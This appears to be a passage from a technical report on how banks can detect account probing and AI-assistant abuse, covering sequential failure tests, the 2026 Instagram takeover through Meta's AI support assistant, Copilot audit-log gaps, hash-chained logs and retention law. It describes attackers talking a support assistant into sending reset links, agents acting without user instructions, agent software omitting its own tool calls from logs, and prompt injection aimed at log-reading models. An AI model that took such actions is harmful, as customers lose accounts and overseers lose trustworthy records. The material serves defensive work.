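The bank also chooses a detection rate, here 90%, and a false alarm rate, here 0.01%. These set the score at which the program raises an alert and the score at which it clears the source:

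alert: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.0001) = 9.1

clear: ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9999) = −2.3

Three failures in a row bring the score to 8.3, and a fourth brings it to 11.1. Three are not enough because, if failures are independent, an honest customer has three in a row about once in 8,000 times, which is more often than the bank's limit of once in 10,000. Four in a row happen once in 160,000 times.

A success doesn't save a prober for long:

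| Lookup | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 2.77 |
| 2 | Failure | 5.55 |
| 3 | Success | 3.99 |
| 4 | Failure | 6.76 |
| 5 | Failure | 9.53, alert |

Under these assumptions, the test would flag 74% of probers by their fifth lookup. Jung and colleagues had similar results on real networks, where their program usually flagged a scanner after four or five attempts. At the larger of two research sites, it caught all 122 scanners that the existing monitor had flagged. It also raised 33 false alarms, of which 29 were web crawlers and proxies. A proxy sends many people's traffic from one address. Bank customers may share an address in the same way through a mobile network or an employer, so the bank should score devices rather than addresses where it can.

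The test by Jung and colleagues counts only the first attempt at each target. If a bank copies it, a customer who mistypes her birth date five times is protected because she adds only one failure. But someone who tries 500 birth dates on one account also adds only one, so the bank needs a separate count of repeated attempts on the same account.

Their program also stops watching a source after clearing it. With the numbers above, two successes at the start are enough to clear a source, and a prober could get those from two accounts they already control. A bank should instead reset the score to zero and keep watching.

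The most serious weakness is the assumed failure rate of 80%. The score tends to fall for anyone who fails less than 36% of the time. A prober with a good stolen list may fail only 30% of the time, which would lower the score by 0.26 per lookup on average. The number of different accounts would still reveal that prober. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) describes a related test based on how quickly a source contacts new targets. In a bank, few honest people ask about a new account every minute, whether or not the lookups succeed. Accountants and people who look after relatives' money are exceptions, but they tend to return to the same accounts.

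### When the probing comes from many addresses

All of these scores fail if the prober uses each device or address only once or twice. Attackers have long done this. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from 138 unique addresses. The attempts ran through usernames in alphabetical order from "aaa", so one attacker was clearly coordinating them, but few addresses made enough attempts to reach a typical limit. Criminals no longer need much skill to do this. FedPayments Improvement's *How Technology Is Driving Account Takeover Industrialization* describes fraud kits for sale that test stolen passwords and hide the user's location.

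The bank can group the same failed lookups in other ways.

| Failed lookups counted by | What the count finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Device or network address | One source that tries many accounts | A prober who changes address after each try |
| Account asked about | Many addresses that guess one customer's details | A long list of accounts with one try each |
| Whole bank | A general increase, wherever it comes from | Probing too small to stand out from normal variation |

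A high count of failed attempts on one account is a good reason to ask for stronger authentication there. Locking the account automatically is riskier, because anyone could then lock a customer out by failing on purpose.

The count for the whole bank is the only one of the three that can find a prober who uses each address once and each account once. Suppose 2,000 failed lookups an hour are normal, and one hour has 2,300. The Poisson model is a standard description of independent events, and in it the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average:

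300 ÷ √2,000 = 300 ÷ 44.7 = 6.7 standard deviations

Chance alone would almost never produce that. Yet if 80% of the prober's lookups fail, the extra failures come from only 375 lookups an hour, less than 1% of the bank's 40,000. Of those 375, 75 succeed, so a prober who continued for 24 hours would confirm 1,800 details.

Real traffic follows the Poisson model only roughly, because failures aren't independent. One customer who has forgotten a detail fails several times, and a faulty app update makes thousands fail at once. Javed and Paxson found that honest users failed about 7 logins in 100, with a standard deviation of 4.24, compared with the 2.55 expected if failures were independent. If the bank's hourly counts varied more than expected by the same factor, 300 extra failures would still stand out, at 4 standard deviations above normal. But if the normal failure rate drifted by a tenth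 from hour to hour, the same 300 would be only 1.5 standard deviations above normal, and an analyst would rightly ignore them. The bank should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, and measure the real variation before it sets a limit.

A smaller increase can be detected if it lasts. Javed and Paxson kept a running total over batches of 100 logins. For each batch, their program added the number of failures and subtracted 12, which is the normal 7 plus a margin of 5. If the total fell below zero, the program reset it to zero, and if the total rose above 20, the program raised an alarm. Normal batches usually lower the total. An attack that raises failures to 17 per batch adds 5 each time, so the alarm comes after about five batches, or one day at that laboratory.

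This method found dozens of coordinated attacks, including one that lasted about a month and a half. Per-source limits would have missed all of them. Javed and Paxson expected two false alarms a year, though their figure of one in 3,720 batches works out to one every two years. But the detector raised 12 false alarms on data from which they had removed known attacks.

An alarm for the whole bank shows when something happened, but not who did it. To narrow the search, Javed and Paxson removed every pair of machine and username that had logged in successfully before, then looked for remaining attempts that shared servers or usernames. A bank's analyst could similarly set aside devices that have already accessed the account in question, then check the rest for a shared network provider, the same order of questions, or a sequence of account numbers that continues from one address to the next.

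### Customers' own AI agents

Since October 2026, some automated activity in bank accounts has had a more innocent explanation. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios based largely on unnamed sources, that major US banks have detected outside AI agents working in customers' accounts, usually with login details the customer had given them. Some agents also phoned call centers or seemed to act without instructions from the user, and many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for what the agent did. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said that bank had seen no "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

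Banks have responded differently to AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi doesn't let agents log in to customer accounts but allows some outside services to read account data with the customer's permission. The broker Charles Schwab blocks Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. Some smaller banks are giving agents access, as Yang describes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

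These agents pose the same problem for a detector as the web crawlers in Jung and colleagues' test. A company that runs agents for 5,000 customers may connect from a handful of addresses, so a count of accounts per address would make it look like it was probing on a large scale. The failure rate distinguishes agents from probers much better. An agent with the right password nearly always succeeds, so the sequential test soon clears its address. The bank should still score each session separately, or a prober could hide among the same company's agents.

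A customer's agent can also repeatedly fail to log in. If she changes her password and forgets to update the agent, it may try the old one every hour for weeks. The score for each source would hardly change, because all the failures concern one account, but the count for that account would rise. A reviewer can distinguish this from probing if the log shows that the same software had logged in successfully before and that the failures began right after the password change.

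Regular timing is good evidence that a program is logging in, but weak evidence of an attack. Javed and Paxson tested whether logins clustered at particular seconds of the minute or minutes of the hour, as they do when a computer runs a task on schedule. The test flagged 363 cases. When they examined the 79 that recurred, they found harmless scripts, including one that had logged in every six minutes for a year. An AI agent that acts only when its owner asks wouldn't show this regularity.

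The accounts an agent asks about are more informative. An agent that works for one customer has no reason to ask about anyone else's account, except to pay someone. If the agent doesn't know the customer's birth date and tries several, it is probing, even if she only wanted her balance. The bank can't tell from the log what she intended, and it should stop the guesses regardless.

Giving permitted agents separate access would remove much of the uncertainty. Each agent would identify itself with its own credentials, and the bank would record which customer approved it and what it may read or do. An analyst could then separate the agent's lookups from other lookups with a single filter. An agent that still used a customer's password would be breaking the bank's rules, but the bank would need the counts of accounts and failures to decide whether it was also dangerous.

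## Account takeover through a support assistant: the Instagram case

In spring 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for a password reset and giving their own email address. A few extra log fields could have exposed these takeovers without recording any conversation text.

### What Meta reported

Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the breach to the attorneys general of several US states. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska on 5 June, describes an AI-assisted recovery tool that emails a password reset link on request to people who can't log in. The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but it sent links to unconnected addresses too. Anyone who received such a link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

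The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It affected 20,225 people, an average of about 460 a day, though daily numbers may have varied widely. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels only on 31 May. Meta didn't explain in its notices why it took 44 days to discover the breach.

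On the day of the discovery, Meta turned off the tool and canceled the outstanding links. It also required affected users to authenticate before returning to their accounts. The letter of 5 June still lists fixing the address check as work to finish before the tool comes back. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users and dated 12 June, says the company has fixed the bug.

### Did the assistant fail, or the check behind it?

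In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. Press reports put more weight on the assistant's compliance, as the title of 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* suggests. Krebs on Security describes a video released by pro-Iranian hackers in which the attacker uses a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home, then asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sends a password reset code to that address. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quotes Meta's explanation but also says that the chatbot complied when hackers simply asked.

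Experts disagreed about what kind of failure this was. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, some call it prompt injection, while Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift blames missing access controls on a model that could take privileged actions. Westnedge's explanation fits the published facts better, because none of these accounts mentions the assistant ignoring an instruction from Meta, as it would have in a direct prompt injection. But Meta's defense holds only for the part of the system that handles the conversation. The assistant could start a password reset, and no other part of the system stopped it from sending the reset link to a stranger.

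The tool call record could show where the fault lay. If the model passed on the address and the recovery service accepted it without comparing it with the one on file, the fault was in the service. Leaving that comparison to the model would be a design fault, because users can persuade a model to skip a check. A bank can avoid both problems by having ordinary code compare the addresses before sending any link.

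### Why a bank faces the same problem

Banks also let assistants handle lost access and changes of contact details. These requests are harder to secure than a question about grocery spending, which a customer usually asks after logging in. Someone who has lost access can't log in, so the control program has no session to compare the request with.

A bank's defenses also depend on contact details, since the bank sends login codes and warnings to the phone number or email address on file. On Instagram, two-factor authentication seems to have stopped the attack. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that the new email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication, but both Meta's letter and the hackers quoted by Krebs on Security indicate that the attack failed on accounts that had it turned on. If a bank's assistant could also replace the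 customer's phone number, the attacker would receive the next code, and two-factor authentication would no longer protect the customer.

### The records that would have exposed it

The table shows what a bank's log could contain for an honest password reset and for an attack like the one on Instagram.

| Event | What to record | Customer who forgot her password | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery request | Account, device, and when the account first used that device | Known device | New device |
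| Identity check | Passed, failed or not run | Passed | Failed or not run |
| Choice of address | When the address came on file | Years ago | Never, or minutes ago |
| Reset sent | Time, and keyed hash of the address | Hash matches the address on file | Hash differs from the earlier address |
| Next login | Time, device, second factor | Known device | New device, no second factor |

The log needs to record the date the address was added to the account because reports of the attack differ about the order of events. According to Meta's letter, the reset link went to an address that was never associated with the account. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that the assistant first replaced the address on the account, and the attacker then requested the reset. A field that recorded only whether the link went to the address on file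 would show a mismatch in the first version but a match in the second, because the attacker's address was already on file when the reset went out.

A bug in the check can also put false entries in the log. If the control program writes "address checked" whenever it reaches the step that sends the link, the log will contain that entry for every fraudulent reset, even if the check never ran. The log therefore needs a separate value for "not run", and a second program should repeat the comparison from other records. The email service can log a keyed hash of the address it sent the link to, and the customer database can supply the hash of the address on file the day before. Both systems need to convert addresses to lowercase before hashing, or the hashes may not match.

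Each night, the second program could list all resets that went to a new address without a separate identity check. At a bank that forbids such resets, the list should be empty, so a single entry is reason to investigate. This is much easier than looking for a rise in failed lookups, which requires the analyst to know how many failures are normal. At the average rate of the Instagram breach, the list would have had about 460 entries a day.

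### A rule for resets and later account changes

A bank could apply this rule to every password reset:

- Before sending a reset, refuse it and raise an alert if the address has been on file for less than 30 days and the person hasn't passed a separate identity check.
- After a reset, raise an urgent alert if the same two conditions hold and a device new to the account logs in within 24 hours.

The second part is needed because the check before sending can fail, as it did on Instagram. A separate program that reads the log can still find the sequence afterwards and end the attacker's session. The 30 days and 24 hours are starting values, and a bank should adjust them to its customers' habits.

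The rule uses the device because attackers can fake a location. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* quotes a December post in which Meta said its systems recognized users' usual devices and familiar locations better than ever. The attackers apparently passed the location check with a VPN.

Repeated reset requests can make an alert more urgent. Reuters reported that Jane Wong, a security researcher whose Instagram account was among those the hackers took, had received several. Like the reconnaissance before telephone fraud, unused resets may show that someone is interested in an account before they get in.

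At a bank, the thief still has to get money out after logging in, so the same idea applies to later changes. Some events affect who can get into an account or who receives its warnings, such as a password reset, a new phone number or the removal of a second factor. Others make it easier to take money, such as a new beneficiary, a higher transfer limit or a replacement card. A bank could raise an alert when an event of the first kind is followed within seven days by one of the second, if both come from a device the account had not used before.

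This wider rule would also catch a thief who controls the customer's real mailbox. The rule for resets would not flag a reset sent to an address that has been on file for years, but adding a new beneficiary from the same unknown device two days later would raise an alert. A thief could avoid the alert by waiting eight days. A longer window would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag more customers who have just bought a phone and are paying a new landlord. The bank can ask those customers for stronger authentication instead of blocking them.

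None of these conditions requires the text of the conversation, so the rules would still work if the bank deleted every message at the end of the session. For the typed email address, the log only has to store a hash and the date the address was put on file.

A prompt injection detector needs the text, but it might find nothing suspicious there. In the video that 404 Media describes, the attacker politely asks the assistant to link a new email address. A customer who had lost access to her old mailbox could write the same thing, so a low score from the detector would be reasonable. The evidence of the attack is in the mismatch between the request and the account's history.

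### How many people were victims?

After a breach like this, a bank has to work out from its log whose accounts the attackers entered. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 accounts without two-factor authentication where someone had reset the password through the tool and an unauthorized party had probably gained access. According to the letter, this number is an upper bound because the owners may have accessed some of the accounts.

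The letter says this only about Nebraska. If Meta counted users elsewhere in the same way, the national total of 20,225 is also an upper bound. However, *this week in security* writes "at least 20,225", and *The Decoder* uses both "up to" and "at least" for the figure. *Android Authority*, citing *The New York Times*, gives about 34,000 affected users, of whom roughly 20,000 had compromised accounts. It adds that thousands more had their usernames changed or temporarily lost control of their profiles, which most people would also call a compromise. A bank that publishes such figures should state which events it counted.

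The log also has to show when the flaw was exploited. Tangermann reports that, according to hackers' messages reviewed by 404 Media, the flaw was several months old. Meta's notices start on 17 April. A bank should search its logs from the day the faulty software went into use, which the record of software changes will show, rather than from the day of the first known theft.

Establishing when the attack ended takes the same care. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost their accounts on the Tuesday after Meta had announced a fix, and that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. In a similar case at a bank, if the log showed no further password resets sent to unknown addresses, the later losses would need another explanation, such as an attacker who had changed a password earlier.

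Two fields would narrow the count: the date when the destination address was put on file, and whether the account had used the login device before the reset. The date alone is not enough, because an owner who has lost access to her old mailbox may legitimately give a new address. In the invented example below, a bank's faulty tool has sent 1,000 resets to customers without two-factor authentication.

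| Reset went to | Next login | Customers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old address | Known device | 600 | The owner |
| Old address | New device | 50 | An owner with a new phone, or a thief who controls her mailbox |
| New address | Known device | 40 | An owner who lost her mailbox, or someone who shares her device |
| New address | New device | 210 | An attacker |
| New address | None | 100 | An attempt that went no further |

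These fields lower the bank's upper bound on the number of victims from 900, which counts every reset that led to a login, to 300. That total includes 210 probable victims and 90 unclear cases. The bank needs to compare each device with those the account had used before the reset. If it uses the current list, an attacker who has logged in twice will look like an owner with a known device.

The bank can therefore warn the 210 that someone probably entered their accounts, ask the 90 whether they made the reset themselves, and tell the 100 that someone may have tried to get in. The 600 almost certainly requested their own resets and don't need an alarming message. If the bank sent the same warning to all 900, these 600 would be two thirds of the recipients, and many of them would call the bank while real victims were waiting for help.

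If the attacker has changed the customer's email address, a warning sent to the address now on file goes to the attacker. To warn the customer, the bank needs the contact details from before the first suspicious event, so the record of each change must point to the old value as well as the new one.

Meta told users to check their recent logins and any changes to their email addresses and phone numbers. It also warned that connected Facebook or Threads accounts might be at risk. The equivalent at a bank would be a joint or business account under the same login, and the bank should log whether the intruder's session opened either.

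Meta wrote in its letter that it didn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed, and it listed everything the accounts could have contained. If a bank logs every payment the assistant fetches, as in the grocery record, it can tell the customer exactly which ones the assistant read for the intruder.

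## When the log itself is incomplete: the Microsoft 365 Copilot case

The detection rules so far depend on the log containing the events they match. In 2025 some audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot did not name a file that the assistant had used.

### The gap and the dispute over telling customers

Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed the gap while testing one of Pistachio's own functions and reported it to Microsoft on 4 July 2025. Copilot's behavior had changed by 10 July, and on 2 August Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would come out on 17 August. Korman's account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, adds that the gap could occur by chance, so an incomplete record doesn't mean that anyone was hiding something. Later in August, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, published by Office 365 for IT Pros, described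 a test in which the records named the files again.

The problem was at least a year old. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, AI start-up founder Michael Bargury had pointed it out at the Black Hat conference in August 2024.

Korman asked Microsoft for a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. Microsoft replied that it assigns one only when customers have to act. Korman cited *Toward greater transparency* (2024), in which Microsoft promised CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft answered that it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical", and on 14 August said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Korman accepts that this follows Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy, because the CVE program's rules also call for an entry when someone other than the supplier needs to assess the risk.

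Korman has the better argument when the flaw is in a log. Fixing a flaw usually ends the customer's exposure, but fixing a log doesn't fill its earlier gaps. An investigator who doesn't know about these gaps may take a missing file name as proof that nobody opened the file. A bank that buys its assistant should require the supplier to report every logging gap, with its start and end dates, regardless of how severe the supplier considers it.

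A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found it. They carried out actions that Microsoft lists as logged, waited 24 hours and compared the log with what they had done. Four kinds of action were missing, including changes to an agent's login requirement and to its conversation logging. Microsoft had fixed all four by early October 2025, but in November the logging of those two changes was unreliable again. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. A bank should therefore repeat such a test after every update.

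### Recording where the data is read

The system that fetches data or performs an action should write the record. For the grocery question, the transaction service returned 23 payments at 14:02:11, and it should log all 23 whether the reply lists them, gives a single total or mentions none. The log then doesn't depend on the text of the reply or the sources cited in it.

The bank still needs the control program's log, because the transaction service has no record of what the customer asked. But if the control program keeps the only record, it can omit events without anyone noticing. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for AI agents, and in all of them only the software running the agent wrote the record. One widely used program, SWE-agent, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, even though no one had altered it. When it refused certain requests from the model,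 it recorded neither the request nor the refusal. In a bank, these unrecorded requests could be attempts to access someone else's account.

People usually miss such gaps when reading. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The best AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals.

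A second log, which the researchers kept outside the agent's own software, did much better. It recorded the agent's traffic with the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Ordinary code then compared this log with the agent's record. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The test covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so a bank would have to repeat it on its own system.

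Recording the model's traffic alone is not enough. In another test, the researchers changed failed test results into passes before the model saw them. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false results too, but the log of the programs that had run exposed all 11 cases. A bank can get that second kind of evidence from its core banking system, which holds the accounts.

### 10,000 reads and 9,970 records

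Suppose the core banking system records 10,000 account reads by the assistant in a day, but the assistant's log records 9,970. An analyst first has to match individual reads to log entries, because a difference of 30 can hide more than 30 errors. For example, 40 reads might have no log entry, and 10 log entries might have no matching read.

To match the two systems' logs, the control program must create an identifier for each tool call, and both systems must record it. The assistant also needs its own login to the core system. If it shares one with the mobile app, nobody can tell which reads came from the assistant.

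*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends comparing the logs in both directions to find events without records and records without events. In its teaching example, a mail gateway shows four emails, but the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Any of these could explain a mismatch at a bank, as could some harmless technical causes.

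In this invented case, all 9,970 log entries match a read, which leaves 30 reads to explain.

| Reads | What the analyst finds | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Same identifier as a read already matched, two seconds later | The control program tried again after a timeout | Log each retry |
| 4 | Entry appears in the next day's log | The call ran across midnight | Match across days |
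| 12 | All from one server, just before it crashed | The server had not yet saved the entries | Save each entry before making the call |
| 3 | Assistant's login, used from an engineer's computer | A test on real accounts | Replace the login details and stop such tests |
| 2 | No customer session at the time | Someone may be misusing the assistant's login | Treat as a security incident |

The last two reads are only 0.02% of the day's total. A bank that ignored differences below 0.5% would never have looked at them.

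The analyst should also check whether the missing reads have something in common. If all 30 came from a new tool that made only 30 reads that day, the log is missing every read by that tool, even though 99.7% of all reads have an entry. The Copilot gap is a reason to run this check by tool, type of request and software version.

The bank can partly rebuild the 12 lost entries. The core system has the account, the time and the number of payments, but not the customer's question. The bank should mark rebuilt entries as such and give the date of the repair, so that nobody mistakes them for records made at the time. If both logs have lost an event, the bank should enter "unknown". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats a lost log as a record-keeping failure in its own right, but not as proof that anyone broke a rule.

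The comparison covers only reads that reach the core system. If the assistant sometimes reads payment data from a temporary copy or a data warehouse, that store needs its own log and its own daily comparison.

### What a hash chain can prove

Reconciliation finds events that the log has missed. A hash chain helps to show whether someone changed the log afterwards. Each record's hash covers both its own contents and the previous record's hash:

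hash of record 2 = H(hash of record 1, contents of record 2)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first record uses a fixed starting value because it has no predecessor. Here are three records for the grocery question, with invented four-character hashes.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:08, message received | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:02:11, 23 payments read | a41c | 7e90 |
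| 3 | 14:02:14, reply sent | 7e90 | c25b |

If an intruder changes "23" to "3" in record 2, the record's contents no longer produce the hash 7e90. The intruder can put the new hash in record 2, but record 3 still contains 7e90 as the previous hash, so the check fails there. If the intruder removes record 2, the check also fails at record 3, because the record now before it has the hash a41c. Kodathala adds a sequence number to each record so that the checking program can distinguish a missing record from an altered one.

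Removing record 3 doesn't break the chain, since records 1 and 2 still fit together. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a chain of 10,000 events by editing and deleting records at ten positions. The check found the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event.

An intruder with full write access can also change record 2 and recalculate every later hash. The bank can detect either kind of tampering only if it keeps the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. If another system holds c25b and the log now ends with 7e90, someone has cut or rewritten it.

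The latest hash has to be copied outside the system often. At one event per second, a bank that copied it every 100 events could lose up to 100 seconds of records without noticing. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. They propose a public blockchain for disputes between organizations that have not agreed on a neutral party. The chain adds little delay. In their test, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds with the chain and 20 with a plain log.

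A hash chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. Dai and colleagues had an agent's software protect its own record with a hash chain, then made it omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with an outside log exposed every omission and invention. A supplier's promise of a "tamper-proof log" therefore does not guarantee that the log is complete.

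The chain should cover a hash of any conversation text, not the text itself. The bank can then delete the text when it has to without breaking the chain, as in Kodathala's design.

### Clocks, access rights and missing records

Analysts need synchronized clocks to put records from several systems in order. If the transaction service's clock is four seconds slow, it will log the 14:02:11 read as happening at 14:02:07, one second before the customer's question. An analyst could then conclude that the assistant had opened her account without a request. All systems should take their time from the same source and record it in UTC, and the bank should raise an alert if any clock drifts by more than a second. Sequence numbers preserve the order within each system even if its clock is wrong.

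Programs that write to the log don't need to read it, and analysts who read it don't need to write to it. If the bank separates these rights, an attacker who takes over the control program can add false records but can't search the log for customers' data. An attacker with an analyst's password can read records but can't remove any. The administrator who manages the log should not also control the place where the bank keeps the latest hash.

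The bank should also make the log hard to bypass. Dai and colleagues ran their agents in a closed network whose only exit was the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. A bank can make a logging gateway the assistant's only route to the core system.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organizations that deploy agents to protect their logs, make tampering evident and set up alerts on audit data. One alert should report when logging stops, and a separate program has to send it, because a crashed logging program can't report its own failure. An assistant that receives a million messages a day averages about 700 a minute, so a minute with no records in the middle of the day almost certainly means a fault.

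The bank can't tell from log volume alone that 30 reads in 10,000 are missing. It can automate Datadog's method by having a program send a fixed question from a test account every hour and check that every expected record arrives. An alert for changes to the logging settings would also help, but Knowles found that these changes were themselves logged unreliably, so the hourly test is still necessary.

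While the log is unavailable, the assistant should refuse payments and account changes, since the bank couldn't investigate them later. It can still answer questions about opening hours.

### AI models that read the log

A bank may want an AI model to search these logs or summarize alerts for its analysts, but text stored in a log can contain instructions to the model that reads it.

The first defense is to treat all log text as untrusted data. The bank can label each field with its source, remove suspicious text before the model sees it, and restrict the model's answers to a fixed set. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested measures like these on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with a simple prompt to 11.8% with the strongest defense. Newer models may resist attacks better, but the bank should assume that some will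 succeed.

The reading model should therefore not be able to close alerts, change detection rules or delete records. It can suggest which alerts analysts read first. If an attack misleads it, the alert stays open and an analyst can still reject the suggestion.

Fixed rules should run beside the model and raise their own alerts, because the wording of a message can't change a count of failed lookups. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields behind any judgment that an event is harmless, so the analyst can check them in the original record. Staff should also review a random sample of the alerts the model ranked lowest, because an attacker would want theirs ranked there.

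Another option is to have the model write a search program instead of judging every record. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), the model sees sample log lines and an instruction to treat them only as examples of the format. Its program then runs in an isolated environment. For logs that outsiders can partly write, the paper suggests having a person review the program before it runs, or generating it several times and comparing the results. The search results need the same protection as the log.

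AI models also misjudge evidence when nobody is attacking them. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three models overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. A bank should therefore use ordinary code to compare the 10,000 reads with the 9,970 records.

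## How long a bank must, and may, keep conversation records

Card rules and financial regulation set minimum retention periods for some records in a bank's log, while privacy law requires the bank to delete personal data it no longer needs. These minimums mostly apply to metadata, such as who read which account and when. EU law usually sets no minimum for the words of an ordinary conversation, such as the grocery question, so the bank needs its own reason for keeping them as long as it does.

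### Minimum periods for security logs

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of rules that card networks such as Visa and Mastercard impose by contract on companies that handle card data. WithPCI's *10.5.1 Retain audit log history for at least 12 months* reproduces requirement 10.5.1, under which companies must keep audit logs for at least 12 months and have the latest three months immediately available for analysis. Companies can keep older records in slower, cheaper storage.

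The requirement applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data. A bank should assume that it applies even to an assistant that shows only the last four digits of a card, because customers can type the full number into the chat at any time. The logs must record who did what, when, from where and with what result, but they don't have to include the text of a conversation.

New York's financial regulator sets longer periods in its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500. The regulation covers companies that operate under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, which generally leaves out banks with a national charter. Under section 500.06, a covered bank must keep records that can be used to reconstruct material financial transactions for at least five years, and audit trails for detecting and responding to cybersecurity events for at least three. Arnold & Porter's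 *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500* (2017) shows that the proposed version required five years for both, which may be why some copies still give that figure. The regulation was amended in 2023, but MorganFranklin's *NYDFS Regulation Amendments Guide* (2023) lists no notable changes to this section.

The three-year rule covers events reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the bank's operations. One blocked injection attempt is unlikely to qualify, although the regulation counts unsuccessful attempts as cybersecurity events. The same instruction in payments to 5,000 customers might well qualify, and when the filter blocks the first copy, the bank can't know whether more will follow. A New York bank would therefore be wise to keep all its filter decisions and tool calls for three years. If a customer pays someone through the assistant, the tool call and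 the customer's approval belong with the five-year records.

The regulation also limits what a bank may keep. Section 500.13 requires a bank to securely dispose of certain personal information it no longer needs for business, unless the law requires the bank to keep it or the way it is stored makes targeted disposal impractical. This information includes account numbers and health information, both of which customers type into chats. Big I New York's *NY Cybersecurity Regulation*, a page from an association of insurance agents, quotes this section in reply to a member who wanted to keep former clients' files in case the clients returned.

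In the EU, banks have had to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. Its detailed logging rules are in Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which lists kinds of events that banks must log, including access, system changes and network activity, but gives no retention period. Each bank must set its own, based on its security and business objectives, the reason for logging the event and its risk assessment.

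A bank therefore breaks the rule if it defines no retention period, but not if it chooses nine months instead of twelve. DORA also requires several of the precautions against incomplete logs. Banks must protect logs from tampering, detect failures of the logging system and synchronize their clocks. They must have automatic alerts for anomalies that affect the completeness of log collection. A daily comparison of account reads with log entries could provide one such alert.

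### When a chat becomes an investment record

When a bank lets customers buy shares or funds by chat, those conversations come under a different law, the EU's directive on investment services (MiFID II). It requires firms to record electronic communications that relate to client orders, including messages intended to lead to a transaction even if none follows. The firm must keep the records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and give the client a copy on request.

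The record-keeping duty clearly covers "Buy 20 shares in Siemens" and probably doesn't cover "What is a share?". A question like "Should I sell my fund before Christmas?" is harder to classify, because the customer may intend the conversation to end in a sale. A bank can't settle this by checking its log for completed orders. The safest approach is to keep the whole conversation for five years as soon as the customer discusses buying or selling a particular investment.

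If the program labels a conversation about selling a fund as a general question, the bank will delete a record the law requires it to keep. Staff should check a sample of conversations labeled as general questions before the bank deletes the text, especially those in which the assistant looked up the customer's investments.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. A bank that offers brokerage through a separate company should make sure its assistant records which company the customer was dealing with.

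### Credit scoring and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum period, but only for high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the act classifies evaluating a person's creditworthiness or credit score as a high-risk use. A score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and a model trained on past decisions can repeat past discrimination.

A service assistant isn't on that list. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, so the same model can be high-risk in one part of a bank and not in another.

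| What the system does | High-risk as credit scoring? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grocery question | No | It reports past spending |
| Explains a loan decision made by another system | Usually not | The other system evaluated the customer |
| Estimates from her transactions whether she can repay a loan | Yes | It evaluates her creditworthiness |
| Marks a possible account takeover | No | The entry excludes the detection of financial fraud |

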